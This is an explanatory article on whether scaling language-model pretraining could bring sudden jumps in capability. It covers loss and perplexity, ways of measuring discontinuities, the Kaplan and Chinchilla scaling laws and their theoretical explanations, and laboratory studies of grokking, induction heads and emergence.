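# Whether scaling self-supervised pretraining could produce sudden jumps in AI capability

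## What pretraining is, and what would count as a sudden jump

Self-supervised pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network starts with random settings and learns to predict what comes next at each point in a very large body of text. This is called "self-supervised" because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. As developers have used more computing power for this stage over the years, prediction error has fallen fairly steadily. Whether further scaling could abruptly improve what models can do matters for forecasting and safety, because laboratories and governments that prepare for gradual change would have little time to react to a sudden jump.

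One reason to look for a sudden jump in pretraining is that much of AI development depends on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large corpus.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about what Dartmouth students like to do on weekends and a list of possible next words that includes "drink", "study" and "aardvark". Wei argues that predicting the next token, on enough data, amounts to doing many tasks at once. For example, a model needs geography to finish a sentence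 about the capital of Peru and arithmetic to finish a line of sums.

Suppose each word in the sentence "Rain fell all night" is one token. After "Rain", a model gives "fell" a probability of 0.10. After "Rain fell", it gives "all" 0.05, and after "Rain fell all", it gives "night" 0.50. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 2.30, 3.00 and 0.69. Their average, about 2.00, is the model's loss on this sentence. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the same calculation and gives two names for the result, cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. A better model might give the three words probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.80, which would lower the loss to 1.38. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.00 means a perplexity of about 7.4, so the first model is, on average, as uncertain as someone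 choosing among about seven equally likely words.

Training consists of repeating this over trillions of tokens. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct tokens more probable. Large models have many billions of parameters. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. Training a standard network takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers then measure the loss on text held out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that give this loss as a function of parameters, data or compute.

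Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and is awkward to use for anything else. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that pass some check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. The published loss figures don't reflect post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

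### Jumps, trend breaks and fast growth

Nearly every new model scores higher than the one before it, so calling a gain "sudden" requires a standard. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed one to compare jumps across the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the size of a gain by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the number of years the gain actually took. In the project's example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

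Suppose a test score has risen by 5 points a year, and then one new model adds 50. That is a jump of ten years' progress, or strictly nine if the new model came a year after the last one, since one year's progress was expected. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls ten to a hundred years of progress in one step a moderate discontinuity and anything larger a large one. These thresholds suit bridges and ships better than language models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, dates only from 2022, and in a field that young a jump of three years would upset most plans. A short record also makes the earlier rate of progress hard to estimate. AI Impacts does not score a data point with fewer than two predecessors, and it calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. If a measure stays flat for decades and then makes all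 the expected progress at once, the jump counts as zero.

A trend break is a lasting change of pace. Suppose the same score goes from rising 5 points a year to rising 15, and keeps that pace. No single year stands out, but after four years the score is 40 points above the old trend, which would have needed eight more years to reach that level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many standard tests, seems to have had a break like this. nostalgebraist (2024) observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that the slope of the best ECI scores about doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was roughly constant before and after. For loss, Cotra and Denain (2026) showed a fit to OpenAI's record with two straight segments that meet in February 2026, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining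 loss*, a post for the testing organisation METR.

A jump and a trend break can happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record by a margin equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and later records rose about eight times faster than before. With few data points, it is hard to tell a jump from a trend break. METR had argued against a jump alone in the scores of Anthropic's models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the large Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit fairly well. AI Impacts' cautious working rule is to keep the old trend after one jump and start a new one after two in a row.

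Growth can also be very fast without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* draws this distinction in the debate over AI "takeoff", the passage to systems far more powerful than today's. Its example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which accelerated enormously along what looks like a single hyperbolic curve. Similarly, a score that goes 10, 20, 40, 80 in successive years gains more in the last year than in all the years before, yet a doubling curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted the 80 exactly. Someone who assumed a straight line would have expected another 15 points, the average yearly gain until then, and would report 2.7 years of progress in one. A claimed jump is therefore always relative to an assumed curve, and the choice of curve can determine whether there is a jump at all. AI Impacts counts eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress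 in the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships if growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, and none if it is assumed to be hyperbolic.

### Loss, capability and the calendar

Developers put in compute, data and better methods, which lowers loss and changes what models can do. A sudden jump could mean that loss falls abruptly as inputs increase, that capability rises abruptly as loss falls, or that capability rises abruptly over calendar time. People who argue about "sudden jumps" often have different kinds in mind. The example of a hypothetical developer with four models shows how much these kinds can differ.

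| Model | Compute (A = 1) | Loss | Test score | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | 10 | January 2021 |
| B | 10 | 1.90 | 15 | January 2022 |
| C | 100 | 1.81 | 20 | January 2023 |
| D | 1,000 | 1.71 | 70 | January 2024 |

Here, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by the same 5%. The score changes much less evenly, rising 50 points as loss falls from 1.81 to 1.71, and the same jump appears when scores are plotted by date. A forecaster with the first three models could have predicted model D's loss to two decimals but would have had no warning of the jump in score.

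In a variant of the example, the score rises by a steady 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the developer gets stuck after model C and for two years cannot make larger training runs work. It then solves the problem and releases D, E and F by July 2025, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Loss still falls smoothly with compute, and the score still rises smoothly as loss falls, but the graph against time shows a flat stretch and then a steep climb. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) interprets OpenAI's real loss record similarly, as two years of research and delayed scaling that took effect all at once, and offers this as the null hypothesis without claiming that it is definitely true. On the years-of-progress measure, the climb in the example is small. Model F scores 35, and the old pace of 5 points a year would have reached 32.5 by that date, so the developer is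 half a year ahead.

Capability can also rise while loss stays the same, because post-training improves. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open models overall. Ivanov acknowledges that it is uncertain whether the leading closed models behave the same way. Still, a jump in test scores is weak evidence about pretraining unless the loss also fell.

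Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. In a post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Both can be right, because overall strength may be predictable even when the arrival of a particular skill, such as finding security holes in software, is not.

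### The problem of units

Measuring a jump in AI capability requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of progress, and no such scale exists. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this requirement with temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. One more point on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, may not always mean the same amount of progress. For example, when a score rises from 90% to 99%, accuracy increases by nine points but errors fall tenfold.

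Stretching a scale evenly doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years of earlier progress. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 an ECI score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, after resetting the scale. A jump comes out as the same number of years on either scale, because the reset stretches the step and the earlier rate of progress equally. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale, however, can make a jump look much smaller. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Taking this measure at face value, Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. In minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it was a little over one doubling. Disagreement about whether a capability jumped is therefore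 partly disagreement about which scale to use.

Loss is a good measure for comparing models within a single series, where the text and tokens are the same, but it depends on how the software splits text into tokens. The sentence about rain had a total loss of 6.0 over three predictions, an average of 2.0. If "all night" were a single token, the same total would be spread over two predictions and the average would be 3.0, even though the model predicted the sentence equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase raises this concern about comparisons across OpenAI's models, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

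Equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in ability either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, and nobody knows how high that floor is. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The report adds that close to the floor, a tiny fall in loss could bring a huge gain in intelligence. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 1.1 to 1.0 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half.

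One partial remedy is to redraw the data on several axes and see whether the jump still appears. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking the units before taking any score seriously, or else giving up on a single number and tracking milestones, or even just comparing sample outputs from two models side by side. Milestones are easier to interpret, but they make all progress look abrupt because a problem is unsolved one day and solved the next.

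### What people expect

Expectations about further scaling fall into three broad groups. A person may hold expectations from more than one group, since they can be about different curves.

Some expect smooth, predictable growth, in which loss follows its fitted curves and abilities improve along with it. On this view, progress might be very fast, but a careful observer could have predicted its pace from earlier models.

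Others expect sudden gains, either because loss drops sharply when someone finds a much better way to train, or because an ordinary fall in loss takes models past a threshold where new abilities appear.

A third expectation is that progress will slow or stall first, because developers run short of good text, computing power or money, or because each further improvement in prediction requires more resources and adds less capability.

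## Theory: why pretraining loss falls smoothly, and when it might not

The expectation of smooth growth rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment and only later tried to explain. An explanation might help predict whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will follow the same curve, which can't be determined just from a formula fitted to past training runs.

### The first scaling laws

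In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and plotted the loss of each. On logarithmic axes the points fell on straight lines, which indicates a power law, in which each doubling of an input such as parameters or compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 if there was enough data. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut loss by about 11%, so halving the loss would have taken roughly a million times as much. It made little difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

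These lines can't continue forever, because loss would approach zero and text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but found that their own laws conflicted at larger scales. Their recipe for efficient training added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss their laws allowed for that much data. The two predictions crossed at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

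A better training method largely removed the conflict. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They traced part of the earlier result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate on a schedule over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. A run that stops partway through a long schedule ends with a higher loss than one planned for that length, so training on less data looked worse than it was. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by about 3.2.

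They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, on a wide range of tests using the same compute. By their fitted formula, the new split between size and data lowered loss by about 0.06. A scaling law describes how loss falls under one training method, so a better method can lower the whole curve.

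### The Chinchilla formula at work

The formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain even for a perfect predictor. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it for a finite time on a finite sample of text. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first penalty, so a huge model with little data gets stuck, as does a tiny model with endless data.

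The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for data is 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly, multiplies N and D by 3.16 each, which reduces the penalties to 0.056 and 0.118 and the loss to 1.86.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead authors explained that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a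 = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| No limit | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Returns diminish steadily. With the published constants, successive tenfold increases lower loss by 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036. Each increase is ten times as large as the one before but removes only about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, the part above E. The formula cannot produce a jump because it has no threshold and its slope changes only gradually.

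The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different estimates of how much improvement was left. The published constants put Chinchilla 0.25 above the floor, and the corrected ones put it only 0.16 above. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants predict a loss slightly below the corrected estimate of a perfect predictor's loss. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the remaining distance, and even that figure is valid only if the formula has the right shape. Nobody has observed the floor, E, and the estimate is wrong if the curve bends somewhere beyond the data.

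This uncertainty matters because, as Kaplan and colleagues argued, the loss's distance from the floor is more meaningful than the loss itself. The last rows of the table could therefore show a trend near its end or the range where the most interesting learning happens, and we can't tell which from the formula.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. Knowing how far the law extends requires an explanation of what the models learn as loss falls.

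### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve might consist entirely of jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) assumes that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that a well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first, and that their frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum is useful on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is positive.

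Take α = 1, so that the shares are proportional to 1/k². Suppose each token depends on exactly one quantum, and the loss on that token is 1 higher if the model hasn't learned it. The most common quantum covers 61% of tokens, so learning it lowers the average loss by 0.61. Learning the tenth lowers it by 0.006, and the hundredth by 0.00006. The avoidable loss is 0.058 after ten quanta and 0.006 after a hundred. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore cuts the avoidable loss to about a tenth, which is a power law, and the curve looks smooth after the first few steps.

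To derive a scaling law from quanta, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta. For data, they assume that a model needs a certain number of examples involving a quantum to learn it, so rarer quanta require larger datasets.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" showed that average loss can fall smoothly in a real network even when the network learns individual skills suddenly. It used an invented task made of 500 separate puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. Each puzzle was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Average loss followed a power law as the networks and datasets grew, but on any single puzzle, the network learned almost nothing below a certain scale and solved the puzzle above it.

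A model could learn a rare but important skill without a visible drop in its average loss. Suppose a skill helps on one token in ten billion and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. A trillion tokens of text contain only 100 examples, so a model trained on them lacks the skill. Ten trillion tokens contain 1,000, so a model trained on those learns it. If the loss on the tokens where the skill helps then falls by 4, the average over all tokens falls by 0.0000000004, far too little to see in any loss curve. Yet the skill might be a way of finding security holes or designing a pathogen, and its importance doesn't depend on how often it helps predict text.

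In the model, larger networks keep gaining such skills even as each increase in size lowers the loss by less. A network with ten times the parameters has ten times as many quanta, and the additional ones are all rarer than those the smaller network had. A flattening loss curve is therefore compatible with a growing number of new abilities, although they may be increasingly obscure.

Michaud and colleagues point out that someone who could estimate how often a skill helps prediction could forecast when it would appear. This would be easier for arithmetic than for a skill nobody has thought to look for. The developer can also change when a skill appears. In the example, if the developer added 900 relevant documents with one useful example in each to the trillion-token dataset, the model would need only a tenth as much data to learn the skill, again with no visible change in loss.

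Michaud and colleagues tested this theory on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens draw on many quanta. They also grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest model seemed to use for each, and found recognisable skills such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is loose support at best. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and grant that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

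Measurements have only partly matched the theory's numerical predictions. If a is the exponent for model size, the exponent for data should be a/(a+1). The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 for size implies 0.258 for data, but the measured value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates the exponent for training time. It proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next, and this model predicts equal exponents for model size and training time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) retains the idea of quanta but finds that networks should learn them gradually and in parallel. If so, a rare skill would improve over a range of scales before it became reliable, and someone testing for it would have some warning.

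Assuming that skills are independent may instead understate how abruptly abilities emerge. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes skills built from more basic prerequisites. A model can then have nearly all of a skill's prerequisites and still fail at it, until learning the last one unlocks several skills at once. Abilities would emerge more abruptly than if each skill depended only on its own frequency, but pretraining loss could still follow a power law in this framework.

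### Curves that bend

Scaling curves do not have to be straight on logarithmic axes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves made of several power laws joined by bends. With a single bend, and with some letters changed to avoid confusion with the Chinchilla formula, it is

y = E + K · x^(−s) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is whatever someone is scaling up, and E is again the floor. K sets the height of the curve and s its initial slope. The bracket adds a bend at x = d. The curve is an ordinary power law well below d, where the bracket is almost 1, and its slope changes to s + c well above d. A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

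The bracketed term makes the bend hard to forecast. With c = 1 and f = 0.1, the avoidable error at half the scale of the bend is only 0.01% below the old power law, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. At the bend itself it is 7% below, and at twice that scale it is 50% below. A forecaster with data up to the halfway point would fit a straight line almost perfectly and have no reason to doubt the fit.

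Caballero and colleagues tested this on a small network learning to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the curve without noise, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to 415 examples. More careful measurement can therefore make the steep fall predictable closer to where it begins, but not far in advance.

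A flexible formula can fit almost any curve after the fact, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so the useful test is whether it predicts points not used in the fit. Their formula gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks in a standard collection. But its advantage was small for language-model loss, which matters most here. On five loss curves, a plain power law with a floor predicted the held-out points to within 0.2%, and allowing a bend reduced the error only to about 0.1%. Pretraining loss has followed far simpler curves than performance on particular tasks. The addition experiment shows why this is weak evidence against a sharp bend far beyond the ranges people have tested, though it is good evidence within them.

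### Why the laws might hold

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that something as predictable as loss must have a simple explanation, which researchers have not yet found. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the training text or the network determines the slope of the loss curve.

The case that the text itself determines the slope of the loss curve is strongest where data is the limiting factor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model needs a lot of data to distinguish these weak relationships from chance, so a larger dataset lets it use words further back. The predicted slope, or exponent, for data is γ/(2β), where two measurements of the text give β, how fast the correlation between tokens fades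 with distance, and γ, how fast the next token becomes more predictable with more context.

The slope calculated from the measurements is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agree with the slopes that Cagnetta and colleagues found when they trained small models on these texts, without adjusting any constant to fit. As in the quantization model, the smooth curve is made up of a series of thresholds, because a model can use context at each distance only once it has enough data. By the same measurements, using context ten times further back in the stories takes nearly 60 times as much training text.

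This theory also suggests how a bend in the loss curve could arise and how researchers might predict it. In the Wikipedia text, correlations faded at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If the formula still holds at longer distances, the slope of the loss curve should change once models have enough data to learn from correlations beyond that point. Researchers could look for changes in how quickly a text's correlations fade before training any model on it. However, the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models handle contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their account applies at those lengths.

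Other work finds power laws with no such pattern in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports them in models trained on random walks through a network of points, a much simplified stand-in for language. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the network fixes the exponents almost regardless of the text. Their argument has three parts:

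- A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the model becomes confident, the training signal fades in a way that makes loss fall with the cube root of training time.
- A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so they interfere with each other. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Its layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, leaving an error inversely proportional to depth.

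Together these give exponents of one third for both model size and data, and one sixth for compute. The one-third exponents are close to the corrected Chinchilla values. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that the same cube-root law can also come from attention, the part of the network that weights earlier tokens by relevance.

If Liu and Gore are right, halving the avoidable loss always takes about 64 times the compute, and better data or a better design can lower the curve but can't make it steeper. A method that reduced avoidable loss by 10% at every scale would have the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute. A developer who adopted several such methods at once would see loss drop suddenly, then continue along the old slope. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis. It rests largely on three papers that Liu co-wrote, and their evidence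 on width and depth is weaker than their evidence on training time.

The rival accounts may describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore note that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, like those from language statistics, match the early part of training, and that loss later falls more steeply, with an exponent near one third. If so, the curve has already bent once towards faster improvement, as models became confident in their predictions. Both groups think better scaling may be possible. Cagnetta and colleagues point to an artificial language on which convolutional networks learned from data more efficiently than transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. If a similar design worked on real text, loss would fall along a steeper curve, and the advantage would grow with scale.

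### What theory permits and what it rules out

Within the range that researchers have tested, and with the training method held fixed, there is strong evidence that a small increase in compute does not produce a large drop in loss. The quantization model gives a reason to expect the same beyond that range. To lower average loss by 0.05, about the effect of a tenfold increase in compute in the first rows of the table, a single new skill would have to reduce loss by 5 units on one token in every hundred. A skill that common should be among the first a model learns. But this argument assumes that learning order depends only on frequency. If a skill helped almost everywhere but was very hard to learn, a model could still learn it late, and loss would then drop abruptly. Small networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have memorised their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking.

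The floor limits how far loss can fall, whether gradually or suddenly. If either Chinchilla fit is right, no discovery could have lowered that model's loss by more than about 0.25 on the same text and tokens. But nobody has a theory that predicts how much ability a model would gain from that reduction. Forecasters often convert loss into test scores with an S-shaped curve, which can turn a steady fall in loss into a rapid rise in score. They can fit this curve to each test only after some models have begun to pass it.

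An important ability could therefore appear suddenly without any visible change in loss. Loss could also drop all at once when a developer changes its methods, or start falling faster, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Neither would contradict any scaling law. The laws don't include time, so they don't limit how fast a developer can move along the curve.

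## Laboratory experiments in which networks learn abruptly

In theory, a network can learn a skill suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. To find out whether this happens, and what changes inside the network when it does, researchers mostly use small networks that they can train many times and analyze in detail. Most of these experiments follow one network through training, so they look for jumps in performance as the number of training steps increases. A few compare networks of different sizes, or networks trained on different data.

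### Grokking and the progress beneath it

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking, a network's late switch from memorised answers to a general rule, in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network trained on half of all possible problems and got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. The rise looks abrupt when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it took up most of the run.

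In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in addition modulo 113, and it began to solve the rest after about 10,000 passes through its training examples. They found that the finished network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a circle with 113 equal divisions, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These add up to 477.9°, or 117.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 37, the correct answer.

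The network does this on five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. To add a and b, it scores every candidate answer c by roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each cosine is greatest when c is correct. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on one circle, but it will be far away on others, so its total score is lower.

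Nanda and colleagues could now measure how much of this method was present earlier in training. They measured "restricted loss" by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output, and "excluded loss" by removing only those five and testing on the training examples. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which meant that the network was coming to rely on the circles, although ordinary training and test loss hardly changed. Test loss fell suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorised answers.

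The network switched from memorisation to the circle method because of weight decay, a common technique that continually shrinks a network's parameters. The circle method can work with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network in this experiment never grokked.

A measure that rises gradually before a jump could give early warning, but Nanda and colleagues could construct theirs only after analysing the finished network, and could not use it to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, reports that researchers typically work in this order, analysing the completed mechanism before looking for it in earlier snapshots of the network.

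Grokking also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Power and colleagues found that on one task, near the smallest dataset that worked, removing 1% of the training data made the network take 40–50% longer to generalise. With much more data, performance on training and unseen examples improved together. A language model is trained on a vast and varied collection of text, so it is less likely to memorise everything first and generalise later. However, learning can still be abrupt when data is plentiful. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough examples to eliminate the gap between training and test loss, both still dropped sharply after a delay.

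### Jumps that are visible in the loss

Two experiments found abrupt drops in loss during pretraining on ordinary text. The first, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), studied 34 transformers as they trained. A transformer contains many attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction the next time "Ada" appears. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it.

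Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses the preceding text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve, which flattened throughout the rest of training, briefly became steeper.

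One-layer transformers, which can't combine two heads in this way, never formed induction heads and never improved much at using earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, some from as few as 15 training snapshots, so another change at the same time might explain part of the improvement.

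The second experiment used BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports that loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps in all three training runs. At the start of the fall, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model then quickly got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

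Chen and colleagues tested whether the first change caused the second by penalising attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, the model showed no clear jump in either. After 100,000 steps it chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for a normal model, and its loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. It had learned another way to predict text, which was useful earlier in training but worse in the end. Encouraging attention between these words throughout training also raised the loss, to 2.39.

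So loss can drop abruptly during a single training run when a network learns a skill that helps it predict a large share of all text. In both experiments, the skill was a basic one, such as using repetition or grammar.

### Predicting the jump from the data

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how the timing of a jump depends on the data. They trained a small transformer on an invented language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A noun could take only properties from its own class. The network saw new sentences at every training step, so more steps also meant more data.

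In an experiment by Lubana and colleagues, a network learned to write grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its loss dropped suddenly and it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects. Shortly afterwards, it improved at other tasks that depend on knowing which words suit each other, such as putting scrambled sentences in order. They think "emergence" should refer to cases like this, in which a network learns a general structure and several abilities improve together.

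Learning which descriptions suit which nouns took longer, and this is the stage the theory covers. A network that has read about tall bakers, left-handed bakers and tall pilots could infer that pilots may be left-handed too, because a chain of links connects "pilot" to "left-handed" through "tall" and "baker". When there are few links, nouns and properties form small, separate clusters, and most such inferences are impossible. Once the number of random links passes a threshold, a transition physicists call percolation occurs: one large cluster forms, and many unseen combinations can be inferred.

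For E nouns and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) links. A class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but a large cluster starts to form at about 400 random links. The network seems to have made such inferences, since it scored 30–35% on these descriptions, and pure memorisation would have allowed at most 20%.

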